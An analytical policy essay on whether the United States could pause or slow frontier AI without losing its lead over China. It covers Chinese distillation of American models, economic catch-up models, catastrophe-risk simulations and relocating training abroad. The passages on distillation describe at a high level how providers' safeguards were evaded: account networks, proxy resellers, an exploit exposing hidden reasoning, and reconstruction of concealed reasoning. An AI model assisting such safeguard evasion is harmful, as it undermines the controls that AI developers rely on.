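Developers can also learn from published methods and examples. In Epoch's best-documented case, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies released similar models within months. Knowing that such systems were possible probably helped these developers, but the cases don't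 show how long they would have taken without the earlier examples.

Developers can also save money by buying training material after frontier companies have. ChinaTalk says that frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and for training environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises. Months later, sellers offer many of the same products more widely and at far lower prices. In ChinaTalk's example, a laboratory pays a tenth of the original price, but that figure is an assumption.

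How much China gains from theft is also a guess. CNAS (2026), an analysis by a Washington think tank, lists industrial espionage, distillation and access to computing power as China's three ways to close the gap. Successful thieves have every reason to keep quiet, so known cases can't establish how much is stolen.

The movement of researchers between China and the US seems less one-sided than the objection to a waiting period requires. Epoch notes that researchers move in both directions and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. But 80,000 Hours says more of China's top researchers are now staying to work in China.

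Access to American chips is easier to measure. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits, and they rent many more advanced chips in data centres abroad. IFP's ratio already includes these chips in Chinese compute, so adding them to the gains from distillation would count them twice.

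A waiting period would leave Chinese developers with fewer new models to distil and methods to imitate, but without tighter export controls, it would do nothing to stop them from buying or renting chips.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation became more valuable when American developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. Hindustan Times reports that American firms spend more than half of their computing power on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that trains on the finished model's answers can skip many of the attempts that model needed.

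In its first large disclosure, in February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the disclosure to the Senate.

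In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. That is about 11 times the February total, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting such campaigns. Alibaba alone collected over 151 million in three months and, like MiniMax, concentrated on software. These are Anthropic's own counts, and several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

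OpenAI has similarly accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and using disguised third-party routers to get around its restrictions, according to Just Security.

Much Chinese distillation is also open and legal. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industry. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Most of that work produces small models for particular jobs, so the number of documents is weak evidence about the frontier.

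### The defences and their weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. In August the companies learned of an exploit that exposed the reasoning anyway, and they have moved to close it. Anthropic has also started charging for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. The two companies and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded for safety research, according to Fudan University.

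Anthropic says early evidence shows distillers harvesting 90% to 99% less data, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in fewer than 1%.

Even if Anthropic's figure is right, a lot of data could still get through. A 90% cut from 180 million messages leaves 18 million, more than the February total. A 99% cut leaves 1.8 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples used in DeepSeek's R1 experiments. Matching a frontier model takes far more data than those experiments did, and a message without the hidden reasoning is less useful. But Anthropic can't count messages that it mistakes for normal use.

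Chinese developers have several ways around the defences. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. OpenAI and Google have legally supplied Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users in June on suspicion of distillation.

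ChinaTalk adds that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. Hiding the reasoning protects even less in coding, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement, because the customer has to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese developer can copy those actions, check the code by running it, and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

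If the defences against distillation hold, the coming year will test IFP's estimate. A company that can no longer distil should fall further behind, until its lag approaches 13 months. But it will be hard to tell whether the loss of distillation caused a longer lag, because the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at almost the same time. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from weaker competitors, argues that blocking both distillation and access to chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

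### The case that China advances by its own efforts

The opposing view is that distillation saves Chinese developers money but isn't the main cause of their progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee that it doesn't fully explain their success, citing their published innovations and talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main conference in the field.

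DeepSeek provides the best evidence that Chinese companies can use compute efficiently. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek also invented methods that other companies have adopted, including a more efficient way for a model to keep track of earlier text.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. Zyphra distils because human experts are slow and expensive, and the developer suspects that Chinese companies do it for the same reason. If he is right, they could replace much of the distilled data by paying Chinese experts, at a higher cost.

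The dependence also varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that start-ups need distillation because they lack data, while the large technology companies have plenty of their own. The article notes that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the large companies distilling, but that changed with the Alibaba disclosure. ByteDance is a better example of a large company avoiding distillation. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought that copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake it. If ByteDance keeps pace under the ban, the case that Chinese companies can advance without American models will be much stronger.

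Epoch replies that efficiency helps a follower catch up only if the leader doesn't gain from it too. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and adopt its methods. They can also run more experiments, and most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models and the design behind modern language models, came from companies with a lot of compute. R1 followed o1, so DeepSeek already knew the approach worked. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch doubts that better methods could make up for that gap.

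Epoch's author admits that the evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a Chinese breakthrough. He also agrees with the other side that distillation can't replace a company's own reinforcement learning. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon Chinese developers could manage without American models, and no leading Chinese company has yet had to do so for long.

Epoch also expects the gap to grow if AI speeds up AI research, because the companies with the most chips can run the most AI systems as researchers. A waiting period like Amodei's would hold back that source of American advantage for as long as the wait lasted.

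## How long could the leading country wait before it was overtaken?

The simplest answer is that a leader can wait for just under the length of its lead. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*, which reviews the 2023 debate on pausing AI, calls this a "Surgical Pause". In his example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West pauses for 1.9999 years. This gives it as much time as possible for safety research and preparing society while still letting it finish first. Alexander would put the pause right before dangerous AI arrives, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones.

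He concedes that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is, and suggests making cautious guesses about both. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, thinks the timing problem is a reason not to stop completely, because a country that stops too early learns nothing more about when the dangerous stage will come and may have no extra time when it does. The blogger prefers measures that a government can tighten or loosen, such as a variable-rate tax. Zach Stein-Perlman warned Alexander by email that if Americans saw China catching up during a pause, they might end it early and use all the chips they had accumulated at once.

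Alexander's rule does not justify stopping regardless of what rivals do. In 2026, he argued against campaigns that ask companies and countries to stop alone with no plan for a race that continues without them. He fears that such campaigns would make surviving the race less likely if a global pause never came. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in his blog post *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that people building something that might kill everyone should stop. A timed pause falls between the two positions because it ends before the rival catches up.

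China is seven months behind on average by Epoch AI's measure, so under Alexander's rule the United States could stop for almost seven months. But China would have less and less to copy during the halt, so catching up could take longer. Alexander partly anticipated this in 2023, when he wrote that China had so far just copied American advances and that its ability to do cutting-edge research remained to be seen.

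### Why a halted leader can stay ahead for longer than its lag

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out how much longer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances in two ways. Its own research covers a fixed amount of ground each month, *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *d*, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, it then changes each month by

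−(a + d × gap)

The gap therefore shrinks fast at first and slowly later, when little is left to copy. Solving the equation gives the gap after *t* months:

gap = (G + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

The follower catches up when the gap reaches zero. At that point e^(dt) = 1 + dG/a, and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

The ratio dG/a compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the leader's speed was a + dG, and the lag was G/(a + dG) months. With no diffusion, the catch-up time equals the lag and Alexander's rule is right. The more the follower depends on diffusion, the longer the leader can stop.

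In an example with round numbers, a six-month lag becomes about 12 months of catch-up time. One unit of progress is what the leader achieved in a month before it paused, so G = 6. A follower that was keeping pace also covered one unit a month. Suppose 0.2 units came from its own research (a = 0.2) and 0.8 from diffusion (d = 0.8/6 = 0.133). The catch-up time is then ln(5)/0.133, or 12.1 months.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's progress per month | Remaining gap if the follower needed no diffusion |
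|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | – |
| 12 | almost 0 | 0.20 | – |

Most of the extra time comes at the end. In a three-month halt, the leader loses 2.5 of its six units, not much less than the three it would lose to a follower that copied nothing. The 12-month figure therefore makes a short wait look less damaging to the leader than it is.

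The leader can regain its lost lead if it resumes at its old speed. The narrower gap leaves the follower less to copy, so the gap widens towards six units again, recovering about half of the loss in five months. This result comes from Gan's equation, not from observed cases, and the leader doesn't recover the loss if the follower doesn't depend on diffusion.

### Is 12 months the right figure?

Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. They judged that China was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then calculated how strong diffusion must be for a six-month lag to take 12 months to close. In his full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The simple formula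 gives 80%, but it would give 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

The 81% therefore follows from the 12-month assumption and can't be used as evidence for it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gan calls its numbers illustrative. Anthropic's Claude helped him derive the algebra and write the simulation code.

A better check uses compute. Gan assumes that a developer needs four times the compute to double its research speed, so the follower in his model does as much of its own research as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute. He also ran the model with followers that do more of their own research but still trail by six months. The compute column below shows the squares of his figures for their research speed.

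| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Follower's compute relative to the leader's | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1/58 | 12.0 |
| 61% | about 1/14 | 9.1 |
| 41% | about 1/6 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 1/2 | 6.0 |
| 0% | equal | 4.4 |

The Institute for Progress's compute ratio of 16 is close to the ratio in the second row, so the catch-up time would be a little over nine months. The whole-country ratio of ten gives roughly eight and a half months, and the ratio of five gives roughly seven and a half. A catch-up time of 12 months would be right only if Chinese developers used their compute much less effectively than American ones.

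In the last row, the follower catches up in less time than its lag, which can happen because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. Alexander's rule can therefore overestimate how long the leader can wait as well as underestimate it, though no current estimate puts China's compute as high as that of the United States.

New evidence about diffusion could change the estimate in either direction. If Chinese developers made most of their progress without copying, the catch-up time is shorter than Gan assumes. If they depend on copying and American companies manage to block it, the catch-up time gets longer. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which Gan uses to represent tighter chip controls, raises it to 13.5.

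A recent delay suggests that Chinese developers depend to some extent on distilling American models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The report of Z.ai's delay relies on an anonymous source, and Moonshot has an obvious reason to deny copying.

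### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's waiting period would slow American developers without bringing them to a halt. Gan's equation covers this case too. If the leader keeps moving at a speed *v*, the gap changes each month by

v − a − d × gap

and it settles at (v − a)/d. As long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes it. Diffusion cannot carry the follower past the leader, because it disappears when the two are level. If the leader moves more slowly than that, the follower passes it eventually, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

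In the example with round numbers, a leader could drop to a fifth of its old speed and stay ahead indefinitely, but it would lose most of its lead. At half speed, the gap would settle at 2.25 units instead of six. If the leader then had to stop, perhaps after an accident, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of 12.

The condition is easy to meet in Gan's full model. A leader at full speed spends half its compute on making models more capable, but it needs to spend only about 0.86% to stay ahead. If the leader spends 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that the follower is very weak. If the follower had a sixteenth of the leader's compute, the minimum would rise to about 3% by the same arithmetic, so the leader could still slow down a lot.

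A country that loses the lead can regain it. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for 36 months and the follower passes it after 12. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after restarting, because its installed compute doubled every six months during the pause and the follower had nobody to copy once it was in front. Whether being behind for two years would matter depends on what the follower could do while ahead. Progress after the restart would also be very fast. Alexander lists such a jump among the dangers of pausing, since gradual progress gives people more chances to find and fix mistakes.

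### When waiting lowers one country's risk and raises the world's

Waiting doesn't necessarily make the world safer, even if the leader keeps its lead. Gan also simulates the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. His simulation begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe for a leader considered alone. Gan calibrated the simulation to these two figures, which are again judgements from the AI Futures Project.

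In the model, danger comes from using a powerful AI system and from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its findings also make later systems safer. A year of this research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

The results depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes. In Gan's main version, this ends the danger from both countries, for example because the winner uses its AI to stop the other country's AI from doing harm. In the alternative version, each country remains dangerous until it finishes.

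| Policy | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if each country must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| The leader delays research use of new models while the follower races | 87% | 97% |

If the first country to finish ends the danger, a 12-month pause by the leader alone does almost as well as one by both countries. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, because a leader pausing alone has to restart at 12 months, when the follower has caught up, or fall behind. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, a pause by the leader alone achieves little, because the follower still goes through the whole dangerous period with weaker safety research. Gan says he assumed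 that the first country to finish would end the danger, and that his model does not show this. No one has explained how that country would do so without a conflict.

The 29% also depends on companies using the freed compute for safety research. If they use it to serve customers during a 12-month pause, the global risk is 71%. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the best unilateral pause leaves a risk of 49%.

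The last row of the table most strongly supports the objection to waiting alone. It covers a delay before developers may use new models in AI research, which is the kind of wait Amodei wants. In Gan's simulation, this delay lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 68% if one ignores the follower, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 87% when the follower is racing.

The difference comes from when the rule slows the leader. Early on, a model that is a few months old helps researchers almost as much as a new one, so the rule slows the leader very little. Later, when models do most of the research and each is much better than the last, being restricted to an old one is a serious handicap. The rule therefore slows the leader most near the end, when both countries' models are most dangerous. Gan puts three-quarters of the risk from full-speed development in the last three months. While the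 leader is delayed during this period, the follower catches up, and its models are similarly powerful but have less safety research behind them.

The leader never loses its lead in this simulation, though at the narrowest point the follower could catch up in 3.9 months. The chance of a catastrophe that starts with the leader falls from 67% to 51%, but the chance of one that starts with the follower rises from 13% to 36%.

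A slowdown spread over the whole period leads to lower global risk. When Gan holds the leader's capability research to 2.5% of its compute throughout, with no extra compute for safety, the risk is 57%. With 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, it is 41%.

The AI Futures Project had recommended the opposite, slowing down late, when the risk is highest and the models are good enough to help with safety research. It made an exception for cases where rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models, and the follower Gan describes is close to such a case.

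Gan's finding is a reason to worry about Amodei's design, but it doesn't show that waiting 60 to 90 days would make the world less safe. The result comes from a delay that Gan selected within his own model. Under his other assumption about the finish, the same delay slightly lowers the global risk, from 99% to 97%. He also fixes the follower's programme in advance, so the follower neither speeds up to exploit the wait nor slows down out of caution. In the earlier formula's terms, he assumes a leakage rate of zero and measures only the harm from a smaller lead.

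### How much delay the proposed waits would cause

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much Anthropic's and Amodei's measures would slow a leading company's progress to two milestones. One is a superhuman AI researcher, which could do all AI research without people. The other is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

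Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait like Anthropic's would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. A law that applied only to a "much more capable" model would probably cause less delay.

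The later milestone is delayed by more than the length of the wait because every new model has to wait again before it can help develop the next. By contrast, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's researchers keep working during those weeks and can use what they learn in the postponed run.

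If China kept its present speed, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up 50% to about 70% of a seven-month lead. The United States would still be ahead, but with little room for a second slowdown. The actual loss should be smaller, because some of China's progress would slow as well.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless wants longer waits than Amodei does. In August it suggested that companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. It argued that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, and that racing would gain little while American companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. A slower pace combined with better security might even leave the United States with a larger lead once models become superhuman. But Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far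 longer than any lead allows. He thinks a country that waits alone mainly gains time to negotiate.

### Which kind of wait costs the most lead?

A ChinaTalk article compares the follower to a cyclist "drafting" behind another, riding close to stay out of the wind and save energy. It examines two ways the United States might slow down alone. The government could limit the compute companies use for development or their use of AI in research, or companies could keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release new models.

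Limits on development slow the leader directly, and ChinaTalk expects them to erase part of the American lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. The Institute for Progress estimates that giving up half would set an American developer back about 3.25 months.

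Release delays work differently because they also keep new models from the follower. Suppose learning from American models is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers. If American companies hold each model back six months longer, Chinese developers go without about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the gap between what each side has in its laboratories would probably stay the same and might grow.

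The gap that customers see could still shrink, because Chinese companies would be releasing models during the delay while the best American ones stayed unavailable. Release delays also protect the lead partly because they do nothing to limit recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's wait before research use is less favourable to the lead. It slows the leader down but lets it sell the new model from the first day, so Chinese developers can start distilling the model while its maker is still forbidden to use it for capability research. The AI Futures Project counts early public access as an advantage because it gives society time to respond. But early access hurts the lead over China, at least until the slower pace means that fewer new models come out.

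ChinaTalk notes that a government could combine limits on development with release delays. For Amodei's proposal, that would mean keeping a new model from the public for part or all of the proposed 60 to 90 days. The leader would still lose time, but the follower would have nothing new to copy in the meantime.

A wait before training slows the leader only to the extent that research stops as well. Judging by Lifland's estimate for the six-week delay, postponing one run would barely reduce the lead, but it would also gain hardly any time. A long halt to all capability research would eventually deprive the follower of new models, which is the case Gan's catch-up formula describes.

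American companies would also lose revenue under either of ChinaTalk's scenarios. ChinaTalk argues that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. That is plausible when a rule binds every American developer, since many customers would stay with the models they already have. But revenue pays for chips, so a long wait could weaken American companies later even if no customer switched to a Chinese model.

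### The case against ChinaTalk's conclusion

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead. But copying may help Chinese developers less with new generations of models than with updates to old ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation first affects post-training, the later stages that refine a model, and therefore the releases between flagships. Large pretraining runs depend more on compute. If he is right, withholding American models for six months would delay some Chinese updates but might not delay the next flagship by nearly that long.

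The defences against distillation also weaken the argument for release delays. If they already block most copying, a release delay deprives Chinese developers of little more. The United States would then have a longer lead and could wait longer, but delaying releases would do less to protect that lead.

China needs only one company to catch up, and it might be an unusual one that depends little on either copying or rented chips. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, while smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai are much more exposed to the new American controls. In Gan's formula, a company like ByteDance, which also bans distillation, has a high *a* and a low *d*, so the leader can't stop for much longer than that company's lag without being overtaken.

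China could respond to an American wait by putting more effort into AI. In the 2023 debate that Alexander reviewed, Nora Belrose predicted that governments outside a pause would increase their support for AI to leap ahead while they could. Neither Gan's follower nor the one in ChinaTalk's six-month example increases its effort in this way. For now, a shortage of chips limits how much China could speed up. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. A wait that began in 2027 would therefore come while some Chinese developers were short of chips, but the same wait a few years later might not, if China can make enough good chips of its own by then.

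The most serious objection is that ChinaTalk's estimates, like Abiri's, come from years when people did most of the research. If new models begin to multiply the speed of research, a month's restriction on using them could reduce the leader's present lead by much more than a month. A rule that reduced the lead only slightly in its first year could therefore reduce it much more later, so an agency with power to extend the wait would have to keep measuring the lead as well as the risk.

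## Can frontier training move to another country?

Estimates of how long a leader can wait assume that the restrained developer stays where it is, but it might move the work abroad. To escape a 60-to-90-day wait by moving, it would need chips, power, buildings, network connections, staff and money in another country before the wait ended.

Moving the model itself is easy. At two bytes per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up about four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could fly it to another country overnight, but would then need enough machines there.

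### Where the machines are

Analysts often measure AI compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year.

Most of this capacity is in the United States. Gomes cites 2025 data that put the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11%, but it measures power and counts chips by owner, not by location. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

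The five largest sites are all American. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026.

| Site | State | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
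| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These figures come from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW.

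Few other countries have anything on this scale. Singapore is one of Asia's main data-centre hubs, and The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* puts the country's total capacity at 1.6 gigawatts across more than 70 facilities. Colossus 2 alone uses more than three-quarters as much power. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, only 30 of which offer the kind of chips AI needs.

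### How quickly each input can move

New chips can go almost anywhere. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, and shipping them to Malaysia is no harder than shipping them to Texas. But demand exceeds supply, so new chips are hard to get. Chips already in use are harder to move, because the owner has to take apart a working data centre, ship the servers and install them again. Shipping chips to many countries also requires an American export licence.

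Getting power usually takes longer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, modelled where companies choose to build and found that how soon a site can start running matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimated that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, so a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open a year sooner. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the same problem might force developers to go abroad.

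Data centers also take time to build. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. When Epoch AI has no better information, it assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network take 150 days between a finished roof and the first computing. A developer that started work on an empty, roofed hall on the first day of a 90-day wait would therefore typically begin computing there two months after the wait ended.

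Training needs very fast connections between the chips inside a site, which the data center provides. The site's connection to the outside world matters less. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

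Staff mostly don't need to move, because researchers can run a distant cluster from their desks. They would have to emigrate only if the law applied to the company and the company decided to stop being a US company.

Money can move to another country faster than the other things frontier training needs, but much of it has already been spent on buildings and chips that the owner can't move. Over several years, new investment can still change where data centres are located. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

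### Three ways to leave

A developer could use a foreign site it already controls, rent capacity abroad, or build a new campus there. These options differ so much in speed that the question of whether training can move needs a separate answer for each.

| Move | Time needed | Main obstacle | Could it beat a wait of 60 to 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a foreign site the company controls | Days or weeks | Size of the site, and work already running on it | Yes, for jobs that fit |
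| Rent foreign capacity | Weeks to many months | Other customers have already reserved it | Perhaps, for smaller jobs |
| Build a new foreign campus | One to two years | Power and construction | No |

The times for using a company's own site and for renting are rough judgements. They assume the company has its software ready and needs no new export licence.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are best placed to move training to their own sites abroad, because they run cloud data centres in many countries, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rely on other companies' buildings. But the cloud companies have filled their foreign sites with customers' work, and few if any of those sites could replace a campus in Indiana or Texas for a large pretraining run.

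AI developers commonly rent compute, even from rivals. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI also points out that there is a lot of compute the leading laboratories don't use, but it isn't necessarily available to rent. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia will go to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. An American developer that wanted 100,000 chips for three months would have to outbid customers with long contracts.

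A wait before research use, like the one Amodei proposes, would be easier to escape than a wait before pretraining. Pretraining needs a huge number of chips in one place for months, but a developer that only wanted its new model to write code and run small experiments could copy the model to several modest clusters abroad. Even a company that could not move its main training run could therefore easily avoid a law that restricted the use of new models only in the United States.

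### One wait or a permanent rule

Nobody would build a campus abroad to avoid one 90-day wait, since the wait would end long before the campus opened. Building would also cost far more than waiting. If the Carnegie Endowment's figure of $500 million a year for an idle 100-megawatt site accrues evenly, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost about $80 million to $125 million. For a 1,000-megawatt campus, the wait would cost roughly $1 billion, while building and equipping a new one would cost tens of billions. Amodei's wait wouldn't leave the existing campus idle, because the company could still serve customers, do safety research and run its older models.

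Under a permanent rule, by contrast, the developer would have to wait again after every major model. It has to build its next campus somewhere in any case, so avoiding the rule would cost only the extra expense of building abroad instead of in the United States. If the foreign site could also get power sooner, moving might save money.

Those choices could matter quickly because the industry is growing so fast. If the world's AI compute kept growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, more than 90% of the compute in existence two years from now would be new. Epoch estimates that the size of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

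But companies have already chosen the sites for much of the next wave. Epoch's five largest planned campuses are all in the United States:

| Campus | State | Planned power for computing (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | 1,632 | 2028 |
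| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,531 | 2027 |

Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has started, so a law passed in 2027 would come too late to move these campuses. Its effect on location would probably not appear until around 2029, and a temporary law that expired before then would give companies little reason to change their plans. A company deciding where to build would care less about the length of one wait than about whether the rule was likely to last and whether moving would exempt it.

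### The closest real test: Chinese training abroad

Chinese companies have spent several years moving training across borders because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions began in October 2022, and China could not make enough good chips itself. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

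US export controls applied to shipping chips but left room for renting them. Southeast Asian countries soon became leading importers of American AI chips. An October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule was unclear about whether this covered chips that a Chinese company used over the internet. The Biden administration tried to limit such access in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

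In 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge said that offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies usually leased space in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran.

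The known deals vary enormously in size. Tan reports that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. That is enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company. ByteDance has a cluster in Norway and rents on a much larger scale from Oracle. ByteDance and Oracle's biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, was expected to reach perhaps 250,000 top-end Nvidia chips in the summer of 2026. If that estimate is right, the cluster is comparable to some of the largest American sites.

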